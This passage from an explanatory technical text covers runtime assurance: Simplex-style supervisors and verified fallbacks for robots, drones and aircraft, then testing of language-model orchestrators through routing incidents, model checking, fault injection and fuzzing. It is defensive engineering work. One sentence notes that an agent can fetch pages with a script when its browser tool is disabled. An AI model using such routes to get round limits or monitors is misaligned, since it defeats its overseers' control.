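The delivery robot's top speed is only 1.5 metres per second, so this example uses a faster outdoor model. It travels towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its fallback decelerates it at 5 metres per second squared. It stops in 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres, so at this speed a state is recoverable if the wall is at least 10 metres away.

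The supervisor checks the gap every 0.2 seconds, and between checks the untrusted controller can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. In 0.2 seconds of full acceleration, the robot travels 10 × 0.2 + ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 2.04 metres and reaches 10.4 metres per second. From that speed it needs 10.4² / (2 × 5) = 10.82 metres to stop. The supervisor must therefore switch when the gap falls to 2.04 + 10.82 = 12.86 metres. For a speed *v*, a period *τ*, a strongest acceleration *c* and a braking deceleration *a*, the switching distance is

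*D* = *vτ* + *cτ*²/2 + (*v* + *cτ*)² / (2*a*).

A supervisor that used the stopping distance of 10 metres as its threshold would fail. Suppose the gap to the wall is 10.5 metres at one check. Because this is above the threshold, the untrusted controller keeps control and accelerates. At the next check, the gap is 8.46 metres, but the robot needs 10.82 metres to stop. The fallback brakes as hard as it can, and the robot hits the wall at about 4.9 metres per second.

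If the sensor can overstate the gap by up to 1 metre, the supervisor has to switch at a reading of 13.86 metres. Without the extra metre, a reading of 12.9 metres could mean a true gap of 11.9 metres, and the robot would hit the wall at about 3.1 metres per second. Other errors also change the switching distance. If a wet road reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the switching distance with a perfect sensor is 15.56 metres. An auditor can redo these calculations with the worst values the engineers have measured.

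The supervisor can switch later if it checks each command before the command takes effect. Phan and colleagues test only the command that the controller has proposed. If that command is to hold a steady 10 metres per second, the robot covers 2 metres before the next check and then needs 10 metres to stop, so 12 metres is enough. This approach requires a model that correctly predicts the effect of each command.

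### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the untrusted controller stayed disabled after a switch until someone re-enabled it by hand. With this design, one false alarm could stop a robot from delivering parcels for the rest of the day. *SOTER*, by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, gives conditions for switching in both directions. SOTER is a programming framework for robots in which the programmer supplies the untrusted controller, the fallback and the tests for danger and recovery, and its compiler generates the supervisor.

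The conditions refer to a safe set of states and a smaller "safer" set inside it. The period between checks is Δ.

| Condition | What it requires | What it means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| P1a | The supervisor runs every Δ, and both controllers run at least that often | The braking program runs at least every 0.2 seconds |
| P1b | Both controllers have the same outputs | Both set the acceleration |
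| P2a | From any state in the safe set, the fallback keeps the system in that set forever | The gap is at least the stopping distance, and the brakes work |
| P2b | From any state in the safe set, the fallback eventually brings the system into the safer set for at least Δ | The fallback must be able to back away from the wall |
| P3 | From any state in the safer set, the system stays in the safe set for 2Δ, whatever the commands | There is room for 0.4 seconds of full acceleration and then a stop |

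The supervisor switches to the fallback if the system could leave the safe set within 2Δ. It hands control back once the system is in the safer set. Desai and colleagues prove that a system with these properties never leaves the safe set, provided it starts there with the fallback in charge.

The supervisor looks two periods ahead because one period may pass before its next check and another before the fallback, which runs on its own schedule, first acts. The figure of 12.86 metres was calculated as if the fallback braked the moment the supervisor switched. In two periods (0.4 seconds) of full acceleration, the robot travels 4.16 metres and reaches 10.8 metres per second, and it then needs 11.66 metres to stop. Under SOTER's rule, the supervisor would therefore switch at 15.82 metres. Checking twice as often would reduce this distance to 12.86 metres.

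To meet condition P2a, the safe set has to account for both the robot's distance from the wall and its speed. It can't include every state in which the robot is not touching the wall, because no fallback could stop a robot from hitting the wall if it was 1 metre away at full speed.

P2b rules out a fallback that only brakes. A robot that accelerates fully from a standstill for 0.4 seconds and then brakes to a stop travels about 0.22 metres. If the fallback stops the robot 0.1 metres from the wall, the supervisor can never hand control back, and the robot stays there until somebody moves it. The safety proof doesn't need P2b, so a system without it may be safe and still get stuck this way.

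Desai and colleagues built a surveillance drone with three such supervisors, one each for its route planner, battery and low-level flight control. The battery supervisor makes the drone land if the charge could soon fall below what a landing requires, and returns control only when the charge is above 85 percent. A second theorem states that the guarantees all hold at once as long as the modules' outputs don't overlap. It does not cover a fallback that works only if another module also switches to its own fallback, a case Desai and colleagues leave to future work.

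The protection slowed the drone. It took 10 seconds to fly between four points with the untrusted controller alone, but could collide with obstacles. It took 14 seconds when a supervisor switched between that controller and the fallback, and 24 seconds with the fallback alone.

### A fallback that nobody has verified

Proving P2a can be harder than building the rest of the system, especially if the machine's motion follows complicated equations. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this proof by checking the fallback's plans while the system runs.

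At each step, the untrusted controller proposes one command. A second controller, also unverified, extends it into a sequence of commands meant to end in a safe state. For the robot, this might be "accelerate for 0.2 seconds, then brake until stationary, then stay there". The supervisor simulates the sequence. If the system stays safe throughout, and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever, the supervisor stores the sequence and carries out its first command. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the supervisor carries out the next command from the last sequence it approved.

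The system therefore always has a complete safe plan stored. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe regardless of what the two controllers propose, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the supervisor never approves an unsafe one. This theorem would also hold for a supervisor that rejected every proposal, so they prove a second one, which gives conditions under which the untrusted controller is always in charge. Every command that controller gives must be recoverable, the second controller must find a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the supervisor must approve every safe sequence.

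The experiment tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft that started on a large circle and flew towards its centre at 807 feet per second. The second controller used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system for drones. Most analysis of that system has dealt with two aircraft at a time, but the experiment had up to fifteen. Aviation rules count a horizontal distance below 500 feet as a near collision, and the supervisor had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

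| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

Both systems were safe with four aircraft, but the networks sent the aircraft on long detours, while the supervisor intervened only as much as the limit required. Fifteen aircraft circled the centre as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

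The margin in the last row is half a foot. The supervisor predicted each flight with the same aircraft model that the experimenters used to simulate it, so these tests could not reveal an error in the model. The supervisor could also be too slow. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If a single processor had to simulate fifteen aircraft in turn, it could predict only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions, but crossing the circle takes almost two minutes.

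In a later version, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the design is a poor fit for systems whose checks often run out of time. They also found that a safe system can fail to get anything done. Simulated robots had to cross a circle to the opposite side. If any proposal was unsafe, all the robots reverted to the stored plan, which sent them out of the circle. Control then returned to the untrusted controller, and the same conflict kept recurring.

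The 2021 paper included a run in which all 12 robots reached their targets. In the later study, an average of 8.3 percent of 12 robots reached their targets over 20 repetitions, and none did in groups of 13 or more. The settings may have differed, but an auditor should be cautious about a single successful demonstration. Sheikhi and colleagues then let the supervisor send only some robots back to the stored plan, which raised the success rate to 99.2 percent for 12 robots and 59.1 percent for 16.

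### Retraining the controller after a switch

Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, keeps a verified fallback and uses each switch to improve the untrusted controller, a neural network. While the fallback controls the machine, the network continues to propose commands, but they are not carried out. A simulation predicts the state each command would have led to, and a training program heavily penalises the network for commands that would have made recovery impossible.

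This was tried on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. Its supervisor switches to the safe fallback if a proposed command would leave the rover too little room to stop 20 centimetres from an obstacle. At full speed, that threshold is a gap of 41 centimetres. The supervisor returns control only when the gap is at least 81 centimetres, so that the two controllers don't alternate constantly.

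The supervisor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues then ran the original and retrained networks without a supervisor from the same 1,000 starting points. Runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller when they are in other places. The supervisor continues to check every command after retraining, so safety doesn't depend on the improvement.

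Another of their experiments shows how a supervisor can affect the controller it protects. They used two methods to train networks to balance a pole. In the first, the program replaced each unrecoverable command with a recoverable one from the fallback, and the network learned from the replacement. In the second, the network received a penalty for its unrecoverable command and the practice run ended. They tested the networks from 1,000 starting points. Every run with the first kind of network ended in an unrecoverable command, and no run with the second kind did. A controller trained only with a supervisor's protection may therefore be dangerous without it.

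### A proof that a computer checks

People make mistakes in proofs about timing, and a wrong switching distance can look plausible. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues wrote the general Simplex argument in a language that a proof-checking program at NASA can verify line by line. To show that a particular system satisfies a safety property *S*, an engineer then has to prove three statements about that system. *M* is the condition that the supervisor monitors, and *G* is what the fallback needs to succeed.

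1. At the start, *S* is true, and so is *M* or *G*.
2. If the untrusted controller starts from a safe state and runs under the monitor, *S* remains true, and whenever *M* is false, *G* is true.
3. If the fallback starts when *G* is true, *S* remains true.

For the robot, *S* could be that it has not hit the wall, *M* that the gap is more than 12.86 metres (or the equivalent at other speeds), and *G* that the gap is at least the stopping distance. The second statement depends on the calculation for the time between checks. It would not hold with the naive threshold of 10 metres, because the gap could already be shorter than the stopping distance when the monitor detected that *M* was false.

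In a simple braking example, Slagel and colleagues did not know how often the monitor had to run until they were working on the proof. The same happened in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, which extended the framework to drones and to handing control back. In its example, one drone follows another, both keep their speed between a minimum and a maximum, and the follower can brake at a rate *A*. The proof required the time between checks to be at most the difference between the maximum and minimum speeds divided by *A*. With speeds between 5 and 15 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the limit is 2 seconds.

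In another example, an aircraft has to stay inside a circular airspace. A learned controller flies it in an inner zone, and a fallback turns it back when it enters the band around that zone. The band must be at least as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus twice the turning radius. For an aircraft that flies at up to 20 metres per second, with a check every half second and a turning radius of 40 metres, the band must be at least 90 metres wide.

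The drone framework has separate rules for safety and recovery. The safety rule covers every possible run of the system, but the recovery rule proves only the much weaker claim that the fallback restores the monitored condition in at least one run.

Aviation also has a standard for such designs, ASTM International's F3269, which describes how to use runtime assurance to keep aircraft systems with complex functions within safe limits. Slagel and colleagues cite the 2021 edition, F3269-21. NASA has published its own preliminary recommendations.

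All four designs tolerate an arbitrarily bad untrusted controller, but each relies on other premises.

| Design | What its designers prove | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| SOTER | The system never leaves the safe set | A verified fallback, punctual programs, and a known range of possible commands |
| Black-box Simplex | The system is safe whatever both controllers propose | A safe plan at the start, an accurate model, and a supervisor that approves only safe plans |
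| Neural Simplex | The system stays recoverable while the network is retraining | A verified fallback, full knowledge of the state, and a correct prediction one step ahead |
| NASA's framework | Three statements about the parts imply safety of the whole | Equations and limits that match the real machine, and checks that are frequent enough |

### Tests on a pendulum, a rover and an aircraft

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* reports two experiments with physical machines. In both, the neural network ran in one isolated part of a computer, and the supervisor and fallback ran in another, so a crash or delay in the first part could not affect the second.

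The first machine was a pole that a motor had to balance upright. The engineers calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds, where 0 means perfect balance and 1 is the edge of the region from which the fallback is certain to recover. The supervisor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell to 0.1. In one test, somebody pushed the pole, the network drove it towards a fall, and the fallback rebalanced it.

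However, the supervisor used the current index rather than a prediction for the next step. The engineers acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction, but they left it out because time and computing resources were limited, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and extensive tests had shown no problems. This is the same shortcut as the 10-metre rule for the robot. A cautious estimate may well leave enough room, but the evidence for that comes from testing rather than proof.

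The second machine was a rover that drove along corridors at up to 3 metres per second. As obstacles came closer, its supervisor limited the speed to 1.5 and then to 1 metre per second, and finally triggered a stop that a person had to acknowledge. When the engineers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. The engineers had set the distances for these limits and the stop by experiment, because wheel slip on the floor was hard to calculate.

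They tested the distances ahead at almost full speed, but made the side distances shorter because cautious ones would have caused constant stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this acceptable partly because the network never commands more than 1 metre per second, so the argument for the shorter side distances relied on the untrusted controller. In another test, they broke that assumption by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover still completed the course, with the supervisor limiting its speed in the bends, but one successful run is little evidence of how much room was left.

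The videos of the Boeing taxiing demonstration by Collins Aerospace and its partners show only that the monitor can act in time on one simulated defect. An auditor would also want to know how many other defects it misses and how often it stops the aircraft for no reason.

### Is the measured state the true one?

Every switching rule uses measurements, and the proofs hold only if the measurements are correct or their errors stay within a known limit. Desai and colleagues assumed that their drone's position estimates were accurate within bounds, all obstacles were fixed and known in advance, and there was no wind.

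If the engineers know the bounds, the supervisor can allow for them. In one test of black-box Simplex, Mehmood and colleagues replaced each predicted position of seven robots with a region that contained every possible position. The calculation took about 2 milliseconds. But the regions were larger for predictions further into the future, because a stored plan doesn't react to new measurements. A system with poor sensors may therefore reject many safe plans.

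There may be no useful bound on the error of learned perception. The delivery robot's camera was wrong by 5 metres at the glass door. Adding 5 metres to every switching distance would cover that mistake, but the robot could then hardly move in a building with narrow corridors.

### Do the programs run on time?

Desai and colleagues flew their simulated drone for 104 hours, over about 1,500 kilometres. The untrusted controllers controlled it for more than 96 percent of that time. A fallback took over 109 times and prevented a possible failure each time. The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash the supervisor had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the fallback in time.

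The theorem was correct, but condition P1a was false because the software ran on an ordinary operating system, which doesn't guarantee when a program will run. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which gives such guarantees, would have prevented the crashes, but they did not test this.

The engineers with the balancing pole did run their fallback on a real-time system. The untrusted neural network took up to 3.976 milliseconds to produce a command, against a limit of 4. This small margin matters little for safety, because if the command is late, the supervisor switches to the fallback and the system only loses some performance. The supervisor's own calculations took a few thousandths of a millisecond. A late command from the fallback can cause a crash, so an auditor should check the fallback's timing first.

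### Can the fallback still act?

A fallback can't undo every action. Phan and colleagues also tested neural Simplex on a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar dangerously, and the device can't raise it again. Its fallback can only turn off the pump. The supervisor therefore has to reject any dose after which the patient's blood sugar could fall too far even with the pump off.

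In other cases the fallback would work, but the designers have delayed it or turned it off. The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is an example of both. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, Uber's software suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency. Uber was concerned about false alarms, and the pause gave the software time to confirm the danger and the human operator time to take over. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels almost 18 metres in a second. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had also fitted an independent emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it while its own software was driving.

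A Simplex proof would have had to include the pause. For the outdoor robot, a one-second pause after each alarm, with the untrusted controller still in charge, raises the switching distance from 12.86 to 28.82 metres. To keep the pause, its designers would have to switch earlier or lower the speed. The operator in Tempe was in effect part of the fallback, so the argument also needed evidence that a person who had watched the car drive itself for hours would react within a second.

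An auditor should check how the system is configured on the road as well as how it was designed, because a proof about an emergency brake doesn't apply if somebody has turned the brake off.

### Can the supervisor measure the danger?

A switching rule needs a hazard that engineers can express in quantities the system measures. For a wall, these are distance and speed. The sensors must also be able to detect the obstacle. Phan and colleagues simulated a rover with 32 distance sensors around its edge and assumed that no obstacle protruded more than 1 centimetre into the gap between two neighbouring beams. All the obstacles in their tests had a radius of at least 25 centimetres. A thin post might break the assumption, and the supervisor would then apply its rule correctly but use the wrong distance.

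Many hazards are harder to express. For example, no sensor measures the distance to a child hidden behind a school bus. Engineers can choose a substitute, such as a low speed limit near any stationary bus. The proof then covers the speed limit, and the auditor has to judge separately whether the limit protects children.

In the bicycle study, the fallback is simple because the checker doesn't have to brake a vehicle. It can return "no reliable answer" at any time before the report goes out. Deciding when to do so is harder, because no instrument measures whether the report is wrong, and the checker has to judge that from the text, the data and the code. If the checker is a language model, engineers can estimate how often it is right, but they can't derive its switching condition from the laws of motion.

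## How can an orchestrator that is itself a language model be tested?

The checker in the bicycle study makes one decision about each report, while an orchestrator makes many as it picks a module for each part of the task, writes the instructions, reads the results and ends the run. If the orchestrator is a language model, engineers can't derive those decisions from equations, so they have to test them. Testing the modules isn't enough, as two faults at large AI companies in August 2025 illustrate. Both involved routers, the simplest kind of orchestrator.

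### Two routing faults

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, GPT-5 combines a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. The router takes into account the conversation's type and complexity, the tools the conversation needs, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

GPT-5's router broke down for part of a day during the launch. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. In the full statement, reproduced by the software blogger Willison (2025), OpenAI also promised to adjust how the router chose models and to make it clearer which model was answering.

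This could happen without a defect in either model. A user with a hard question could get a fluent answer from the fast model, with no sign that a better model was available. The system card focuses mainly on the fast model and the reasoning model. Evaluating either one bypasses the router, so the score is the same whether or not the router works.

OpenAI also trains the router continuously, using signals such as when users switch models by hand, which answers they prefer and whether answers are correct, so a test of the router can go out of date even if neither model changes. Manual switching is an imperfect signal because users who don't realise that the fast model answered have little reason to switch.

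The fault at Anthropic was in the software that distributes requests among servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), from 5 August some requests to its model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would allow inputs of up to a million tokens, and users got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8 percent of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of requests were affected.

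About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-ups usually went to the same server. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix on all platforms two weeks later.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, the evaluations were noisy, and two other bugs were producing different symptoms at the same time. It adds that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

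A rough calculation shows how little such a fault changes an average score. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of test questions correctly, but only 70 percent when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong server, the average falls by 0.08 percentage points. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. Even if 16 percent of requests go to the wrong server, the average falls by only 1.6 points.

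Checking the route directly is far more sensitive. Suppose engineers record which type of server handles each of 1,000 short requests, and each request independently has a 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted. The chance of seeing at least one error, which is enough to reveal the fault, is 1 − 0.992<sup>1,000</sup>, or more than 99.9 percent. But the requests have to pass through the same router that real users depend on. Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, partly to catch errors like this one.

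### Switching between models in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic made switching between models part of its safety measures. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes classifiers, programs that sort requests by topic. They flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work that could speed up development of the most capable AI systems. In Anthropic's apps, a request to Fable 5 that triggers a classifier goes to an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at release), and the user receives a notice. Developers who use the model through their own programs get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

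If a harmless question triggers a classifier, the user needlessly gets a weaker model, which is a routing error. Anthropic acknowledged that it had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and said it would work on precision afterwards. In its launch announcement, it reported that the classifiers trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. This figure includes requests the classifiers were right to catch and omits any they missed, so it isn't an error rate. It is still an upper limit on the share of sessions with false alarms.

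Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains the rules for two later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the same text may trigger another switch while it remains in the conversation. A test of only single typed questions would miss both effects. Anthropic identifies the categories with the fewest false alarms as of September 2026 but doesn't give the rates.

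Anthropic labels each of these answers with the model that wrote it, so an auditor has a record of the routing. OpenAI began testing a different arrangement in September 2025. Its system may switch models when a conversation becomes sensitive or emotional, but it decides separately for each message, according to a post by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). A routing error on one message need not affect the next, but a long conversation involves many more decisions that could be wrong.

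A company can also remove the router's choice of model. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from free users and ChatGPT Go subscribers to a reasoning model. This removed the router's errors on those questions, but also the benefit to users when it would have chosen correctly.

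### What engineers can prove

An orchestrator usually runs inside a fixed program, or shell, that determines which module may follow which, what tools each may use, how many steps a run may take and when it ends. The shell is conventional software, so engineers can prove properties of it even if they can prove nothing about the language model inside. In model checking, a computer checks every state allowed by a description of the shell and reports any that breaks a stated rule. As in the Simplex proofs, engineers assume that the untrusted component, here the language model, may do anything the design permits.

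Suppose the shell for the bicycle study has these rules, and also limits the coder to two runs:

| Stage | Permitted next step |
|---|---|
| Research | Code |
| Code | Check |
| Check | Publish if the checker accepts the report; edit if it wants small corrections; code again if it rejects the report |
| Edit | Publish |

A state consists of the current stage and the number of times the coder has run. If a rejection counts as a stage of its own, there are only 11 reachable states and five possible runs:

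1. The checker accepts the first version.
2. The checker asks for small corrections to the first version, and the editor publishes it.
3. The checker rejects the first version and accepts the second.
4. The checker rejects the first version and asks for small corrections to the second, which the editor publishes.
5. The checker rejects both versions.

Runs 2 and 4 publish a report that nobody has checked since the editor changed it. Run 5 reaches a deadlock, a state in which a run has not finished but has no permitted next step. The rules require the coder to try again, but the limit forbids it.

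Ordinary tests could easily miss the deadlock. If the checker has an independent 5 percent chance of rejecting each version, only one run in 400 reaches the deadlock. A model checker finds it no matter how rare it is.

Sending every edited report back to the checker would close the unchecked path, but the checker and the editor could then pass the report back and forth forever, since only the coder has a limit. Model checking would also reveal this loop. The designers could guarantee that every run ends by limiting it to 20 steps, after which the shell returns "no reliable answer". The shell could return the same answer when the checker rejects a second version. With seven stages, at most two coder runs and at most 20 steps, there are no more than 7 × 3 × 21 = 441 states, which a computer can check in moments.

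*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fault in ShortsMaker, an open-source program in which four agents make a video. A director agent has to assemble the video and then end the run, which takes two turns in a row. The program's settings didn't allow any agent two turns in a row, so the director could not end the run and got stuck in a loop. The fault lay in the combination of the director's instructions and the rule about turns, each of which could have worked in another system.

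These proofs leave much unproven. A shell can guarantee that a check comes before publication, but not that the checker notices a mistake. It can also guarantee that an agent never calls a certain tool, but the agent may get the same result another way, for example by fetching web pages with a script when its browser tool is switched off. And because the proof is about a description of the shell, what it proves may be false of the real program if an engineer leaves a transition out of the description.

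Some shells have few rules to check, because in many systems a language model picks the next agent in each round. Hui and colleagues note that a fixed order of agents is easier to control but may adapt less well to changing tasks. A designer who wants stronger proofs may therefore have to accept a less flexible system.

### Cases with a known correct route

Engineers can only sample the choices that the orchestrator makes inside the shell. The simplest test is a list of requests, each with the route that a person considers correct. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used 26 such cases to test routers with four options: call a tool, run code, split the task, or answer by reasoning alone. In 16 ordinary cases, the flags attached to the task matched what it required. In the other 10, the flags were missing or misleading, but the task's description made the right choice clear.

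| Router | Ordinary cases | Misleading cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same route | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Flags and keywords | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| Comparison of words in the description | 88% | 100% | 92% |
| Language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The flag-based router did worse on the misleading cases than a router that ignored the request. The word-comparison router, which matched the description against a fixed example of each route, routed all ten correctly without a language model, so the flag-based router failed because of its input rather than the difficulty of the cases.

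The router's overall score of 62 percent depends on the mix of cases. The same router would be right 99 percent of the time if one real request in 100 had misleading flags, and it would score 100 percent if engineers tested it only on ordinary cases.

The language model's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Chen and colleagues ran the model on the cases three times with the same result, but repeating the cases doesn't test new kinds of request. They estimate from its ten correct answers that its accuracy on misleading cases is between 72 and 100 percent. By the same rule as for miles driven without a failure, showing that a router misroutes less than 1 percent of requests would take about 300 varied cases without an error. Chen and colleagues also assigned the correct routes themselves and designed the misleading cases as a worst case for flags.

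A list like this detects wrong choices for the kinds of request it includes. It is less useful when experts disagree about the best route, and it doesn't test what the orchestrator does after choosing, such as whether it gives the coder complete instructions.

### Pairs of requests

If nobody knows the best route, testers can compare the routes of two requests that should go the same way. For example, "How many cyclists were injured in 2024?" and "Give me the number of cycling injuries for 2024" should both go to the researcher. If they go to different modules, either at least one route is wrong or the choice between those modules doesn't matter for this request. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. A program can generate thousands of such pairs by rewording requests, changing names or adding irrelevant details, without anyone having to label the correct routes.

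Testers can also use pairs of prompts that should be routed differently. GPT-5's router is meant to respond to explicit requests, so adding "think hard about this" to a question should make the router more likely to choose the reasoning model.

Because a language model's output is partly random, testers first have to measure how often the router sends identical requests to different modules. If it sends a particular request to the coder 90 percent of the time and to the researcher 10 percent of the time, two copies of that request will go to different modules in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of trials. Two differently worded versions of the request suggest a problem with wording only if they go to different modules more often than that.

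This method doesn't detect consistent mistakes. A router that sent every request to one module would pass every test in which two requests should go to the same module. Pairs of requests can therefore extend a list of labelled cases but can't replace it.

### Deliberate faults at the interfaces

Testers can inject faults to see what an orchestrator does when a module sends back something wrong, which routing tests don't show. Zhou and colleagues injected faults in their study of damaged messages. They explain that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Engineers can also repeat the same injected fault after a repair.

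An agent receives messages from other agents, replies from its language model and results from its tools, and each of these interfaces needs its own tests. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a program that can inject faults at all three. Another tool, MAS-FIRE (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026), lists 15 types of fault, eight within an agent and seven between agents. According to Chen and colleagues, MAS-FIRE introduces these faults by changing prompts, replies or the routing of messages, and its developers tested it on three existing systems, MetaGPT, Table-Critic and CAMEL. Chen and colleagues add that it compares models, types of fault and arrangements of agents, but doesn't compare methods of routing or count how many stages an error passes through.

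Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations in which each stage used an earlier result. They used the prompt to introduce five kinds of fault from the MAST list, with 30 runs for each. They then repeated the experiment with the same calculations presented as a loan application that passed from an intake officer to a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager.

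| Fault | Correct final result, arithmetic | Correct final result, loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| Ambiguous instructions | 30% | 40% |
| Corrupted information in the context | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting results from agents | 0% | 0% |
| Action taken too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed in the arithmetic version, the model did the calculation itself. The three faults in the last rows are latent, meaning that they produce no error signal and later stages use a wrong value. Retrying did not help because the fault was still present at each attempt, and the retries delayed detection.

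A more capable model made little difference. Claude Opus 4.8 got the right answer in 10 percent of the arithmetic runs with conflicting results, and in none of those with the other two latent faults. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did not recover from any latent faults. Both models recovered from every tool failure.

The two versions of the experiment also work as a paired test. The calculations were identical, but the business wording lowered the success rate after a tool failure from 100 to 70 percent. An auditor who tested an orchestrator only on abstract problems could therefore overestimate how well it handles faults in office work.

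Chen and colleagues also varied the length of the chain and introduced one fault at the start. On average, faults other than tool failures spoiled 0.93 later stages in a chain of three and 4.67 in a chain of seven. This growth is partly due to the chain's design, in which each stage depends on an earlier value, so an uncorrected error must spread to every later stage. In other systems the error may stop sooner, as when Zhou and colleagues' worker looked up another table after losing one.

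Chen and colleagues gave a language-model router the correct value from the previous stage and let it correct the faults. It recovered from 83 percent of the latent ones, compared with 8 percent for simpler routers. In a larger repetition, it recovered from 67 percent with that value and 8 percent without it. The router could use a trustworthy value, but it hardly ever detected the fault without one. An auditor should therefore check what information a supervisor received in a test and whether it will have the same information in use.

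The experiment is limited because a single model worked through all the stages, so there were no separate agents or real messages between them, and the faults existed only as text in the prompt. But Zhou and colleagues, who used separate agents, also found that resending messages did not help when the evidence was incomplete.

Fault injection reveals how a system responds to the faults that testers thought of, but it may miss faults that are on nobody's list.

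### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, a program runs a system repeatedly with automatic variations to find failures that nobody has listed in advance. Coverage-guided fuzzing also records which parts of the system each run reached, and favours the variations that reached new parts. FLARE, a tool by Hui and colleagues, applies this method to teams of language-model agents.

FLARE begins by having a language model read the system's source code and write a specification of how the agents depend on each other, when a run should end, what each agent has to do, and how it should use its tools. Another model lists the behaviours to cover and the permitted orders of agents. In ShortsMaker, if the agents could speak in any sensible order, there would be two permitted orders, because either the voice actor or the graphic designer could go first. Six independent agents would have 720 permitted orders.

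The program then varies the settings. It may switch one agent to a different language model or change its temperature, which controls how random its output is. If the system has no fixed order, the program may also change the order in which the agents are listed at the start. It starts from several requests but doesn't reword them, because a reworded request could have a different correct result. After the runs, one language model compares the logs with the specification and reports violations, and another reviews those reports.

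Hui and colleagues tested FLARE on 16 open-source applications, each between 80 and 550 lines long. It covered 96.9 percent of the permitted orders of agents, compared with 87.4 percent for the best of three other fuzzing tools. It reported 56 failures other than crashes:

| Type of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| An agent did its task wrongly or not at all | 25 |
| An agent misused or failed to use a tool, or the tool failed | 16 |
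| The run ended too early or did not end properly | 11 |
| An agent acted out of order | 4 |

In one case, an agent told to analyse property in Rome processed data for Milan. In another, an agent wrote a program that needed a nonexistent software package. When the program failed, the agent running it crashed, and the whole task failed because there was no fallback.

FLARE also found five crashes. The other tools found between two and six crashes but no other kinds of failure, which they weren't designed to detect. One of them covered 90.1 percent of the behaviours of individual agents, compared with about 91 percent for FLARE. It could have triggered many of the same failures without reporting them, because it had no specification to check the results against. High coverage alone is therefore a poor guide to how many failures a test will catch.

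The count of 56 depends on the judgement of language models. Three of the researchers checked the specifications by hand and found 61 of the 64 parts correct. For the reported failures, they describe only the review by the second language model. When they replaced GPT-4.1, the model behind FLARE, with Gemini 3 Pro, FLARE reported 67 failures in the same applications. Hui and colleagues attribute the increase to Gemini's better reasoning, but some of the extra reports could be false alarms, and results also vary by chance between runs.

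A specification based on the code can also repeat the designers' mistakes. In the bicycle study, FLARE might treat publishing without another check as correct because the code has the editor publish the report. FLARE varies the settings but keeps the wording of requests fixed, so it is poorly suited to finding a router that chooses wrongly because of an unusual phrase, and paired requests are better for that.

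### Traces

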